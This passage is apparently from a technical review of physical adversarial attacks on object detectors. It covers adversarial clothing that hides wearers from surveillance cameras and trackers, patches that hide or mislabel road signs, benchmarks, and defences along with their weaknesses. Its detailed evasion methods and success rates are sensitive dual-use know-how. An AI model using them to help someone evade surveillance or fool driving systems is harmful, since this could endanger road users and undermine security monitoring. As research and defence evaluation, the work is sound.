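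To get realistic cloth movements, the researchers filmed people walking in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard. Software can easily find the corners of the squares, and their positions in two frames show how the cloth deformed. The optimisation then applied these deformations to the adversarial pattern, along with the usual changes in size, angle and light.

The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer. The digital figures come from videos with the pattern inserted by computer.

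| Pattern on the T-shirt | Detector | Digital | Worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard pattern, recomputed | YOLO v2 | 24% | 18% |
| New pattern without warping | YOLO v2 | 48% | 37% |
| New pattern with warping | YOLO v2 | 74% | 57% |
| Cardboard pattern, recomputed | Faster R-CNN | 22% | 14% |
| New pattern without warping | Faster R-CNN | 34% | 26% |
| New pattern with warping | Faster R-CNN | 61% | 47% |

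In the worn tests, two or three people walked in front of a phone camera, one of them wearing the printed shirt. Against YOLO v2, the shirt succeeded in 64% of frames indoors, 47% outdoors, and 59% with people and places that were not in the training videos. Xu and colleagues describe the drop in success from digital to worn tests as around 10%, but their average success rates fell by 17 percentage points for YOLO v2 and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Both detectors used a strict threshold, reporting only people detected with at least 70% confidence.

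The shirt worked well up to about 4 metres from the camera and 20 degrees to either side. At 30 degrees the success rate dropped sharply because part of the pattern was out of view, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer record the pattern clearly. Close to the camera, the detector missed someone running on the spot in 63% of frames, someone crouching in 53%, and someone sitting in 32%.

A pattern made for one of the two detectors rarely fooled the other, with digital transfer rates of 10% and 13%. Xu and colleagues then optimised a single pattern against both, giving more weight at each step to whichever detector the pattern was fooling less. In the digital test, this pattern hid people from YOLO v2 in 53% of frames and from Faster R-CNN in 47%.

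#### Other worn tests

*3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) also accounted for wrinkles, the curve of the body, viewing angle and partly covered patterns. It reports 86.56% success against YOLO v2 in digital tests, and up to 100% for a wearer standing still and up to 77% for one in motion. The two results with a wearer are best cases, so they can't be compared directly with Xu and colleagues' averages.

The results in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* were weaker. On image files, its pattern reduced YOLO v2's average precision from 63.6 to 10.7, while a plain grey rectangle in the same place reduced it only to 48.0. Average precision is a score from 0 to 100 that takes both missed people and false alarms into account. When printed on sweatshirts, the same kind of pattern hid the wearer from YOLO v2 in about half the photographs but was much less successful against other detectors.

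The researchers took 360 photographs of one person wearing eight different shirts at ten places, including some without any pattern. The photographs showed the wearer from the front and the back at two distances, but not from the side. There were 40 photographs of each shirt, so a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points even if the photographs were independent.

In this study, thin-plate-spline warping made the pattern less effective, both in image files and on the shirt. The researchers think the extra distortion made the optimisation harder. Their results may differ from those of Xu and colleagues partly because they simulated random crumpling, whereas Xu and colleagues copied the movements of a real shirt.

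Factors other than cloth also weaken the patches. The researchers made paper dolls from printed photographs of people, put small paper patches on them, and photographed the result. These flat patches worked only slightly better than full-size posters held by real people, and both did worse than the digital versions. The researchers attribute most of this loss to the camera, which reduces the picture to pixels, processes it and compresses it.

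### Patterns that work from every side

A patch on the chest goes out of view when the wearer turns. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) explain that covering a garment with copies of the patch only partly solves this problem, because the camera sees pieces of several copies and the patch was optimised to work as a whole. They wanted a texture that would work whichever part of it the camera saw.

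If a pattern with four columns, 1-2-3-4, repeats across the cloth, a camera may see 3-4-1-2, which never occurs in training if the program always uses the complete patch. Hu and colleagues therefore cut their training samples at random positions, treating the pattern's right edge as joined to its left and its top as joined to its bottom, so that pieces crossing a seam are also optimised. They applied this method to the input of a network that generates the texture. Because the network performs the same operation at every position, a larger input produces a larger texture with the same properties.

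Hu and colleagues made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the printed cloth. Three people turned slowly in a circle 2 metres from a fixed camera, once in a laboratory and once on a brick path outdoors, giving 192 frames for each garment. They report that the clothes substantially reduced the performance of several detectors across these angles.

In 2022, Hu and colleagues decided against optimising the texture on a 3D model of a clothed body because rendering software could not reproduce the natural movement of cloth. A year later, Hu, Chu and colleagues used such a model in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023). They randomly warped the 3D surface to bring it closer to real fabric, and they made the pattern look like ordinary camouflage.

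They built the camouflage from a Voronoi diagram, which divides a surface into regions according to the nearest of a set of points. Moving the points changes the shapes of the coloured patches. Choosing one colour from a short list is harder to optimise because, like Faster R-CNN's selection of regions, the choice has no useful gradient. A method called Gumbel-softmax replaces the choice with a mixture that gradually becomes a choice:

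P = softmax((Z + g) / τ)

Z holds a score for each option, g is random noise that makes the program try different options, and τ is the "temperature". The softmax function turns the results into shares that add up to 1. With scores of 2 and 1 and no noise, the shares are 73% and 27% at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1, the first option gets more than 99.99%, so the mixture is almost a single colour. Hu and colleagues printed the camouflage on T-shirts and trousers and reported high success rates against several detectors. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) later tested adversarial clothes against detectors with added defences.

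#### How the older designs do in newer tests

Two groups re-tested both designs using rendered images. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured success rates of 39.1% for the 2022 texture and 73.6% for the 2023 camouflage on the detector YOLOv5. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rendered people in many poses and tested the designs on Faster R-CNN. The 2022 texture succeeded in 12.1% of cases and the 2023 camouflage in 3.6%.

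The two studies thus disagree even about which design is better. Each group compared the older clothes with its own new designs, and the two groups used different detectors and poses.

The measured success rate also depends heavily on the rule for counting a detection. Yan and colleagues got their figure of 12.1% by counting a person as detected if a box overlapped the true outline box by at least 10%. When they required an overlap of 50%, the success rate of the 2022 texture rose to 62.2%. So in about half of all cases, the detector detected the person but placed the box badly, and a guard watching the screen would still see a box there.

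Yan and colleagues' own pattern succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 93% of cases in the digital test. For a physical test, one person wore the pattern on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers outdoors while a drone filmed from changing distances and angles. Yan and colleagues report that it remained effective against several detectors.

#### AdvTiles

AdvTiles, from August 2026, also imitates camouflage but assembles it from small square tiles. The optimisation adjusts the shapes inside each tile and uses Gumbel-softmax to choose a tile for every position. Extra loss terms make neighbouring tiles match at the edges and prevent the optimisation from using only a few tiles.

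The program maps the finished pattern onto the clothes of a 3D human model and renders the model from many directions, at different sizes, in different light and against different street scenes. The model's body shape stays fixed, so the optimisation prepares the pattern for changes of viewpoint but not for the folds and poses that Xu and colleagues simulated.

The table gives digital success rates by horizontal viewing angle. Random camouflage is a similar-looking pattern that nobody optimised.

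| Pattern | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 24.0% | 14.1% | 49.3% | 29.5% | 37.6% | 48.4% |
| 2023 camouflage | 49.0% | 19.6% | 77.0% | 37.2% | 44.9% | 66.5% |
| AdvTiles | 98.3% | 97.3% | 96.1% | 95.2% | 99.7% | 98.6% |

The success rate of AdvTiles varies little with viewing angle, which is its main advantage over the older camouflage. The detector missed nearly half of the side views even with random camouflage, so the optimised pattern added about 47 percentage points there, compared with 83 at 45 degrees. Distance reduced the success rate more than angle did, from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres, where random camouflage reached 32.2%.

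Much of the advantage over older patches comes from covering more of the body. When Wang and colleagues repeated the 2022 texture across the whole outfit in the YOLOv5 test, its success rate rose from 39.1% to 96.9%, close to AdvTiles' 97.5%. Thys and colleagues' cardboard pattern, repeated the same way, rose from 12.6% to 62.1%. AdvTiles' added benefit is that its pattern looks like ordinary camouflage.

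The researchers also tested recent detectors, including YOLO26, published in 2026. Clothes designed for YOLOv8 fooled YOLO26 in 63.2% of cases and YOLOv5 in 75.8%, again in rendered images. These transfer rates are much higher than the 10% to 13% that Xu and colleagues reported, although YOLO models are more closely related to each other than to Faster R-CNN.

In the physical test, people walked indoors and outdoors wearing AdvTiles clothing, the 2023 camouflage or ordinary camouflage. AdvTiles succeeded more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles across 360°, while the 2023 design's success rate fluctuated widely. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, so the side-view misses in the rendered images probably came from the rendering. The main text doesn't give the number of wearers or frames, so the precision of the 90% figure is unknown.

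### Patterns that switch on

A loud print can attract a guard's attention even when the software misses its wearer. A camouflaged pattern is less noticeable, and one that stays hidden until the wearer needs it is less noticeable still. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) describes triggered patches, which an attacker can activate at a chosen moment. A system may therefore pass every test while the pattern is off and fail once the pattern is on.

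Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, applied this idea to a black T-shirt. A heat-sensitive dye covers a printed pattern. Heaters in the shirt turn the dye transparent, revealing the pattern, and the dye turns black again as it cools. The heaters also form warm shapes visible to a thermal camera, so turning them on changes both ordinary and infrared images.

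During design, the program first tries many outlines for the heated area and keeps those that hide the most people from an infrared detector. It then fixes the outline and uses EOT to optimise the colours inside it against a detector for ordinary images.

The pattern starts to appear after about 30 seconds of heating and is complete within 50 seconds. A camera recording 30 frames per second takes 1,500 frames in 50 seconds, so the wearer has to switch the shirt on well before entering the camera's view. Once it is on, the pattern stays the same. Neither this shirt nor any of the other garments described here can show a different pattern in each frame, as a wearable screen could in principle do, for instance to suit the current viewing angle.

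Long and colleagues report a success rate above 80% in real surveillance scenes. They filmed people in rooms, a lift, a shopping centre and a street. In their examples, detectors miss the wearer but find people nearby. They do not break the success rate down by detector, place, wearer or camera type.

Their digital results are more detailed and differ greatly between the two kinds of image. The rate is the share of people whom the detector finds without the pattern but misses with it.

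| Detector | Ordinary images | Infrared images |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 54.4% | 85.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 49.9% | 88.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.8% | 83.3% |
| DETR | 38.4% | 80.2% |

If the 80% figure also applies to ordinary images, the shirt worked much better on real people than on image files, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found. This may be because Long and colleagues made shirts only from the ten patterns with the best digital results. The filmed scenes may also have been easier for the attack than the photographs in the digital test.

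The pattern covers only the centre of the shirt, so a wearer who turns sideways can be detected, as with the earlier T-shirts. In the researchers' examples, it worked up to 35 degrees from straight on and up to 30 metres away. Beyond that distance, it still misled the infrared detector, but it was too small and blurred in ordinary images to mislead the detector that used them.

### Missed frames and tracking

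The success rates for worn clothing are based on individual frames or photographs. But surveillance systems may also use a tracker, and Dela Cruz and colleagues point out that a tracker can gather evidence about a person over dozens of frames.

The number of missed frames needed to hide a walking person from a tracker depends on how many detections the tracker requires to start a track and how many misses it allows before dropping one. Suppose a camera records 30 frames per second, and the tracker starts a track after three detections in a row and drops it after 30 misses in a row. The wearer can avoid being tracked by never being detected in three consecutive frames, but once a track has started, they must go undetected for a full second to escape it.

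The next table shows what this would mean for someone who crosses the camera's view in ten seconds, if the detector misses each frame independently with the same probability.

| Frames missed on average | Chance of crossing without being tracked | Chance that 30 given frames are all misses |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 80% | 14% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 76% | 4% |
| 98% | 99.8% | 55% |

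When worn, Xu and colleagues' T-shirt had an average miss rate of 57% against YOLO v2, which would be practically useless against this tracker. At 90%, the wearer would usually cross without being tracked, but the tracker would be unlikely to lose a wearer it was already following. A system that raises an alarm at the first detection would be harder to evade, because even at a miss rate of 98%, the chance of 300 misses in a row is only about 0.2%.

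Neighbouring frames in real video look alike, so misses come in runs rather than independently. For example, a person in a shirt with a pattern on the front might face the camera for six seconds and then turn away for four. If the detector misses every frame while they face the camera and none after they turn, it misses 60% of frames overall, close to the average for Xu and colleagues' shirt. The wearer stays hidden for the first six seconds, and the tracker picks them up a tenth of a second after they turn.

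The weakest viewing angle can therefore matter more than the average, so AdvTiles' similar results across angles are more relevant to tracking than a high success rate at one angle would be. The garment studies report rates for individual frames or photographs. To test the effect on tracking directly, researchers would have to run a tracker on the videos and report how long the wearer goes untracked.

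An attacker may also target the tracker. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe attacks that make a tracker swap two people's identities or continue a false track. The system can then follow the wrong person even when the detector finds everyone in every frame.

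## Repeat tests with other scenes, cameras and defended models

The people who design an attack usually choose the scenes, camera and model used to test it, so their success rates don't show how well it would work in someone else's photographs or on a model with an added defence. Three benchmarks (shared collections of test material) vary the scene, distance and viewing angle far more than most attack studies do. Other researchers have tested patches and clothes on newer or defended detectors.

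### Patches photographed by volunteers

For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) used EOT to design 60 patches, 20 for each of three detectors. Each patch is an appearing attack, meant to make a detector report one of ten objects, such as an apple or a suitcase, where there is none. In the summer of 2019, the researchers gave 20 volunteers three printed patches each, about 25 centimetres wide, to photograph with their phones. Each volunteer had to photograph the patches in at least five public places, indoors and outdoors, at various distances and angles. This produced 1,011 photographs.

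The table shows how often each detector reported, with at least 30% confidence, an object at the position of a patch designed for it. In the digital test, the researchers pasted the patches into image files.

| Detector | Intended object, digital | Intended object, photographed | Any object, digital | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
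| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Patch size, as well as printing and photographing, could explain the drop. The patches typically filled about 2% of a photograph, compared with 5% to 25% of a digital test image. Among Faster R-CNN's patches that covered less than 10% of the picture, the intended object appeared in 7% of digital images and 15% of photographs. It appeared in all nine photographs where a patch covered 10% to 20%. For this detector, the small size of the patches may explain most of the drop in the intended-object rate. However, the any-object rate still fell among the small patches, from 80% in digital images to 41% in photographs.

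Some of the any-object detections may have little to do with the adversarial pattern. Detectors often reported round patches as frisbees or doughnuts and square ones as televisions or books. Every photograph contains an adversarial patch, so these detections can't be compared with detections of an ordinary colourful board.

Viewing angle had a smaller effect than size, at least up to 45 degrees. Faster R-CNN reported the intended object in 21% of photographs taken almost straight on, 16% of those taken at up to 45 degrees, and none of the nine taken from farther to the side. In photographs, the patches transferred poorly to other detectors. Patches made for Faster R-CNN caused RetinaNet to report the intended object in 37% of digital images but only 5% of photographs, and never caused SSD to report it in photographs.

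### Patches rendered onto real road signs

APRICOT's photographs can't be used to test a new pattern, because the old one is already in the picture. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, started from street photographs without patches and wrote software that adds any pattern to the signs in them. The benchmark covers 14,651 signs in 8,433 photographs. For each sign, it stores a perspective transformation that fits the patch to the sign's size and tilt, and two numbers for the lighting:

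P′ = αP + β

P is the value of a pixel in the patch as designed, and P′ is its value as rendered. α sets the contrast and β the brightness. The program estimates α and β from the photographed sign. If the dark parts of a shaded sign have a value of 0.1 and the bright parts 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, then β is 0.1 and α is 0.4. The program then renders a white area of the patch, with a value of 1, as 0.5. Hingun and colleagues checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, with and without a printed patch.

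They ran white-box attacks with one patch for each type of sign, meant to make the detector miss or mislabel any sign of that type. For comparison, they repeated the attacks in a simpler kind of test, common in earlier work, with a single drawn sign pasted onto random backgrounds. The table gives the share of otherwise detected signs that the detector missed or mislabelled in the 11-type version of the benchmark. DINO is a transformer-based detector.

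| Patch | Faster R-CNN, drawn / real signs | YOLOF, drawn / real signs | DINO, drawn / real signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 25 cm | 73.1% / 39.2% | 88.6% / 38.9% | 56.9% / 28.0% |
| 25 × 50 cm | 88.3% / 56.1% | 91.1% / 52.8% | 72.6% / 38.4% |
| Two of 25 × 50 cm | 99.6% / 82.0% | 100% / 86.1% | 96.4% / 83.5% |

The smallest patch succeeded about half as often on real signs as on drawn ones, but the largest patches still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Hingun and colleagues note that earlier stop-sign attacks used patches of about the largest size, so the new results don't contradict the high success rates in those studies. The tests on drawn signs also didn't predict which types of real sign would be easiest to attack.

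Lighting explains part of the gap. Removing the lighting adjustment raised the attack's success by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN, a larger effect than the geometric transformation had. Another likely reason is that the simple test used the same drawing to design and test the patch, while real signs differ from one another.

In a harder version of the benchmark with 100 types of sign, the smallest patch raised the miss rate by only 11 to 18 percentage points. The attacker had just 5 example pictures per type, compared with 50 in the 11-type version, which may have weakened the patches. In both versions, the patches were never printed or photographed.

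### One patch from thousands of viewpoints

Each photograph in APRICOT and REAP shows a scene from a single position. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (May 2026) instead reconstruct real scenes in three dimensions from many photographs, using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small, partly transparent coloured blobs. They attach a patch to an object in the reconstruction and can render it from any position. This lets them map the viewing conditions under which the patch works, which they call its operational envelope.

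To check the renderings, Yuan and Zhang put printed patches on seven real objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 pictures per scene. They then rendered each scene from the same camera positions, and also tried the usual shortcut of warping a flat patch and pasting it onto the picture. The table shows the share of images in which a transformer-based classifier gave the target label at selected distances and angles.

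| Distance and angle | Real photographs | Flat overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m, under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m, over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| All images | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

For close views from the side, the flat overlay predicted 60% success for patches that almost never worked. AdvScene was much more accurate for those views, but it overestimated success beyond 3 metres, where the overlay was closer to the real rate.

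Yuan and Zhang report "99.30% aggregate ASR consistency" between renderings and real photographs. This figure is 100% minus the difference between their overall average attack success rates (ASR). Overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so it does not mean that the rendering and the photograph gave the same result in 99.3% of cases. Because of the errors at longer range, Yuan and Zhang base their main conclusions on short and medium distances, but a car needs to read signs from much farther away.

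Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to 59 scenes with an object in the middle and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, rendering 2,457 views of each. Targeted attacks worked best near the view the patch was designed for, and their success dropped sharply as the camera moved away from it. Tilting the camera sideways mattered less, since this barely changes the patch's shape. In the driving scenes, success also depended on the direction in which the camera moved, because a car sees a roadside sign from one side. They tested two detectors, YOLOv8 and the transformer-based RT-DETR, and the patches failed under different conditions on each.

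Without EOT, the patches had almost no effect outside the original view. Simulating rotation, scaling and changes of perspective considerably widened the range of views in which they worked, while simulating only blur, noise and compression did not help. Restricting the colours to printable ones made little difference, but the patches were rendered rather than printed, so this test could not have shown a benefit. Yuan and Zhang also did not vary the lighting or the weather.

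### Older patches on newer detectors

In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tested whether patches designed for YOLOv2, a 2016 detector, also hide people from other detectors. They pasted the patches onto photographs of people and measured average precision, which is low when the detector misses many people. Each detector's score without a patch is defined as 100, as in Thys and colleagues' test.

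| Detector | Random noise | Thys and colleagues' patch | New patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 92.2 | 25.0 | 22.2 |
| YOLOv5, second-smallest version | 93.8 | 33.3 | 37.7 |
| YOLOv5, largest version | 88.4 | 80.7 | 78.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.5 | 72.6 | 68.9 |
| DETR (transformer-based) | 77.7 | 51.2 | 48.9 |

The new patch groups pixels into larger areas of uniform colour, so that less of the pattern is lost when the image shrinks. Both patches transferred well to a small version of YOLOv5, but on the largest version the older patch lowered the score by only 8 points more than random noise did. DETR was more vulnerable, though noise alone lowered its score by 22 points.

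For the physical tests, Bagley and colleagues displayed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, which kept the pose and position the same for every patch. The effect on YOLOv2 generally weakened between 2 and 9 metres, but it jumped erratically. They also tested the patches physically on the other detectors, but the results "were not good enough to be reported." The digital scores for DETR are therefore weak evidence of how a patch would perform in front of a camera.

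YOLOv5 and DETR both date from 2020, but there are a few results for later detectors. AdvTiles clothes designed for YOLOv8 also fooled YOLO26, from 2026, in most rendered images. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked RF-DETR, a recent transformer-based detector, with a patch of the type Thys and colleagues introduced. RF-DETR's average precision was 72.7 with the patch, compared with 37.0 for Faster R-CNN. They don't give RF-DETR's score without a patch, so the size of the drop is unknown. Both results come from computer-generated or computer-edited images, so they don't show how well a printed pattern would work against these detectors.

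### Training on attacks and masking the patch

The owner of a model can prepare it by training it on attacked images, a method called adversarial training:

min_θ E[max_p J(f_θ(A(p, x)), y)]

The inner maximum, the attacker's part, finds the patch p that causes the highest loss J when the operator A pastes it into the picture x. The outer minimum adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that loss. Because the model changes during training, the program has to keep computing new patches.

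In REAP, adversarial training cut the smallest patch's success rate on real signs from 39.2% to 5.1% on Faster R-CNN, from 38.9% to 12.7% on YOLOF, and from 28.0% to 0.1% on DINO. Even with this training, the largest patches succeeded 53.6% of the time on Faster R-CNN and 64.3% on YOLOF. Hingun and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may be sufficient protection in the real world, but these results support that only for small patches.

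After adversarial training, DINO missed 6.1% of signs without a patch but, surprisingly, only 1.1% of signs with the smallest patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had adapted too closely to the patches used in training. To check, they gave the attacker an advantage by designing a separate patch for every sign, but the attack's success rate on DINO rose only to 2.7%. They still call for more research before anyone relies on the result.

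Other defences look for the patch and remove it before the detector processes the picture. *Segment and Complete* (SAC, 2021) trains a network to mark the pixels of a patch, then extends the marked area to a complete shape and blanks it out. For the paper's test on physical patches, annotators outlined every patch in the APRICOT photographs.

Braunegg and colleagues had already trained a patch finder on artificial examples, and it reached an average precision of 94.3 on their photographs. A version trained on patches of random noise scored 93.6, so the finder had probably learned to spot bright, detailed surfaces in general, which ordinary patterned clothing can also have. In a later test with rendered people in harmless, randomly patterned clothes, adding SAC lowered a detector's average precision from 88.5 to 48.5.

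An attacker who knows about such a defence can design a pattern that it misses. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, and a defence tested only against older patterns may fail against one.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified defences aim to protect against every patch up to a given size, including patches nobody has designed yet. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does this for image classifiers by covering parts of the picture with a set of masks, arranged so that at least one mask completely covers the patch wherever it is.

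In the first round, the classifier labels the picture once under each mask. If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. If they disagree, it runs a second round for each mask that produced a minority label, keeping that mask in place and adding each of the masks in turn. If the label stays the same every time, PatchCleanser returns it. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

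The guarantee applies to any picture that, before a patch is added, the classifier labels correctly under each mask alone and each pair of masks. With 36 masks, that means checking 36 single masks and 630 pairs. If an attacker then adds a patch to such a picture, one first-round mask hides the patch completely and so produces the correct label. If all the first-round labels agree, they must therefore be correct.

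Now suppose a different mask leaves the patch visible and the classifier gives a wrong minority label. In the second round, one of the added masks covers the patch, leaving only the original picture under two masks. The classifier labels this correctly, and because its answer has changed, PatchCleanser rejects the wrong label. If the correct label is in the minority, the classifier still gives it when any second mask is added to the one hiding the patch, so PatchCleanser accepts it.

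This argument doesn't depend on what the patch looks like or what the attacker knows. But the guarantee applies only to pictures that pass the check, and only against a single patch no larger than the designers assumed. Two stickers at opposite ends of a stop sign violate that assumption unless one mask can cover both.

PatchCleanser's masking fails against an adversarial shirt and trousers because they cover most of the body, so a mask large enough to hide the pattern also hides the person. The classifier then can't reliably recognise the person, and the picture fails PatchCleanser's check. The clothing attacks also target detectors, whereas PatchCleanser protects classifiers.

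### One set of clothes against nine defences

Patch size also matters for defences without a certificate. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, from October 2025, first tested an enlarged patch against FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. With a patch of the usual size, the detector's average precision stayed above 53 with FNC, compared with 37.3 without it. FNC no longer helped when the patch was one and a half times as wide and designed to defeat it.

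The researchers then designed patterns for a shirt and trousers. They optimised one set jointly against three versions of Faster R-CNN: one undefended, one with adversarial training and one with FNC. They tested this set on those three versions and on seven more, each with a different defence.

In the test of worn clothes, two people turned in a circle in front of a camera. The attack counted as successful in a frame if the detector drew no box with at least 50% confidence that overlapped the person by more than half, so a badly placed box also counted as a success for the attack. The first column of figures gives average precision on rendered images of the jointly optimised set, where a low score means the attack worked. The other two columns give the attack's success rates for worn clothes.

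| Defence | How it works | Rendered, joint set | Worn, set made for undefended model | Worn, joint set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.2 | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on faint noise | 11.1 | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| FNC | Limits strong internal signals | 3.7 | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| LGS | Weakens areas with abrupt pixel changes | 1.2 | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| IDBD | Masks areas dense in detail | 0.8 | 25.0% | 69.5% |
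| SAC | Finds and masks patches | 0.6 | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| APE | Limits signals in suspicious areas | 0.4 | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| UDF | Adds a trained frame to the image | 1.7 | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| Jedi | Replaces areas dense in detail | 17.2 | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| NAPGuard | Finds patches with a separate detector | 0.6 | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Adversarial training almost completely stopped the clothes designed for the undefended detector from working. The joint set, whose design took this defence into account, succeeded against it in 64.8% of frames, and a set designed only for this defence succeeded in 76.6%. Testing only the older clothes would have made the defence look nearly perfect.

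SAC and NAPGuard gave exactly the same rates as no defence, which suggests that they did not detect the clothes as patches. Jedi scored best on the rendered images but ranked fifth of the nine defences when the clothes were worn. The researchers conclude that its top score depended on the limited realism of the rendering.

The rates for worn clothes are all consistent with a test of 128 frames, or 64 per person, so differences of a few points mean little. Neither person was tested in harmless patterned clothes. The 5.5% rate shows that the adversarially trained detector seldom missed these two people otherwise, but there is no similar check for the other detectors.

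This version of adversarial training had prepared the detector for faint noise over the whole picture. None of the nine was a detector trained on patches, like those in REAP, and the study does not describe any of them as certified.

### A defence that looks for contrast

In April 2026, three of the clothing study's authors and two colleagues proposed a new defence, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD). Zhang and colleagues observed that adversarial patches and clothes contain stronger contrasts than ordinary surfaces, both in fine detail and in coarser shapes. ASD measures these contrasts with a wavelet transform. For a block of four pixels, with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it computes three differences:

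½(b + d − a − c), ½(c + d − a − b), ½(a + d − b − c)

ASD measures contrast within each 2×2 block of pixels from left to right, from top to bottom and along the diagonal. If both left pixels are 0.2 and both right pixels are 0.8, the first difference is 0.6 and the other two are 0. ASD combines the three differences into one strength, averages it with those of neighbouring blocks, and blurs the area if the average exceeds 0.17. It also repeats the calculation on scaled sums of each block to detect coarser patterns.

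An attacker could try to stay below the threshold with a fainter pattern, so Zhang and colleagues combine ASD with a detector adversarially trained against faint noise. They argue that any pattern will be either strong enough for ASD to find or weak enough for the trained detector to withstand.

Their proof shows that small pixel changes produce small wavelet values, but this argument also requires that small wavelet values imply small pixel changes. A large area of uniform colour is a counterexample, because it can differ greatly from the original surface and still have no contrast except at its edges.

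Zhang and colleagues tested the defence against adaptive attackers on digital images. One attack computed gradients through the whole defence, another penalised strong wavelet values, and a third restricted the pattern to a narrow range of brightness. The third attack reduced average precision on images with patches to 58.8 when the defence used ASD alone. Adding adversarial training kept average precision at 88.0 or higher against all three attacks.

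The combination was less successful against larger patterns. The table gives average precision for Faster R-CNN under adaptive attack.

| Attack | Adversarial training alone | With ASD |
|---|---|---|
| Cardboard-style patch | 55.5 | 88.0 |
| T-shirt patch | 9.6 | 62.0 |
| 2022 clothing texture | 29.1 | 70.1 |
| 2023 camouflage | 39.6 | 54.6 |

Without an attack, the score was 96.1, so camouflage still lowered the defended detector's score by more than 40 points. On YOLOv8, ASD's average lead over the next-best defence was less than 5 points, and LGS scored higher than ASD against camouflage, 60.4 to 53.1. The full version of ASD takes about two and a half times as long per image as the detector alone.

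The physical test used existing videos of people in the 2022 and 2023 clothes, with 192 frames for each design. The combined defence scored 100 on both, but adversarial training alone had already scored 99 and 100, which left almost no room for ASD to improve the score. Both sets of clothes were designed to attack an undefended detector, and Zhang and colleagues did not make any designed to defeat ASD. They argue that digital attacks are the harder test because printing usually weakens a pattern, but Jedi's results in the clothing study show that a defence can also do worse on real clothes than on rendered ones.

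## Tests of complete driving software

Most of the success rates so far are for a classifier or detector working alone. In a self-driving car, a tracker compares each detection with earlier frames, and the software may also check it against a second sensor or a stored map. A planner then chooses a speed, and the car needs some distance to brake to that speed. A wrong detection changes what the car does only if it gets through all these stages in time.

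### How long a stop sign has to stay hidden

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second), and its detector can find an ordinary sign from 45 metres away. A car that travels at speed v and brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

to stop. Hard braking at 6 m/s² takes 13.4² / 12 = 15 metres, so a hiding attack has to work from 45 metres down to 15. Closer than that, the car can't stop at the line even if the detector finds the sign. The car covers those 30 metres in 2.2 seconds, and a camera taking 20 frames per second records 45 frames in that time.

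The table repeats the calculation for other speeds and for gentler braking at 3.4 m/s². The calculation assumes the stop line is level with the sign and leaves out computing delays.

| Speed | Braking | Distance needed to stop | Where the sign must stay hidden | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hard | 10 m | 45 to 10 m | 62 |
| 25 mph | Gentle | 18 m | 45 to 18 m | 48 |
| 30 mph | Hard | 15 m | 45 to 15 m | 45 |
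| 30 mph | Gentle | 26 m | 45 to 26 m | 28 |
| 35 mph | Hard | 20 m | 45 to 20 m | 31 |
| 35 mph | Gentle | 36 m | 45 to 36 m | 12 |

A slow car that brakes hard is the hardest to fool, because the pattern has to keep working until the car is 10 metres from the sign. Patterns that hide a sign tend to work better at long range, where the sign is small in the picture, and a fast car that brakes gently has to start braking at that range.

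The tracker makes the last few metres of the stretch especially important. Suppose it starts a track after four detections in a row, and a pattern hides the sign perfectly from the 30 mph car until the car is 20 metres away, then stops working. The pattern has worked over five sixths of the stretch, but the camera records about seven more frames before the car is 15 metres away. That is enough to start a track, so the car still stops.

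### Stop signs in a closed loop

In their 2023 study, Wang and colleagues tested five combinations of a published stop-sign attack and a detector. They printed full-size signs and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They placed the signs at the roadside, whereas earlier studies had placed them straight ahead. They then calculated how often each detector found the sign, using at least 400 frames from each of nine distance bands.

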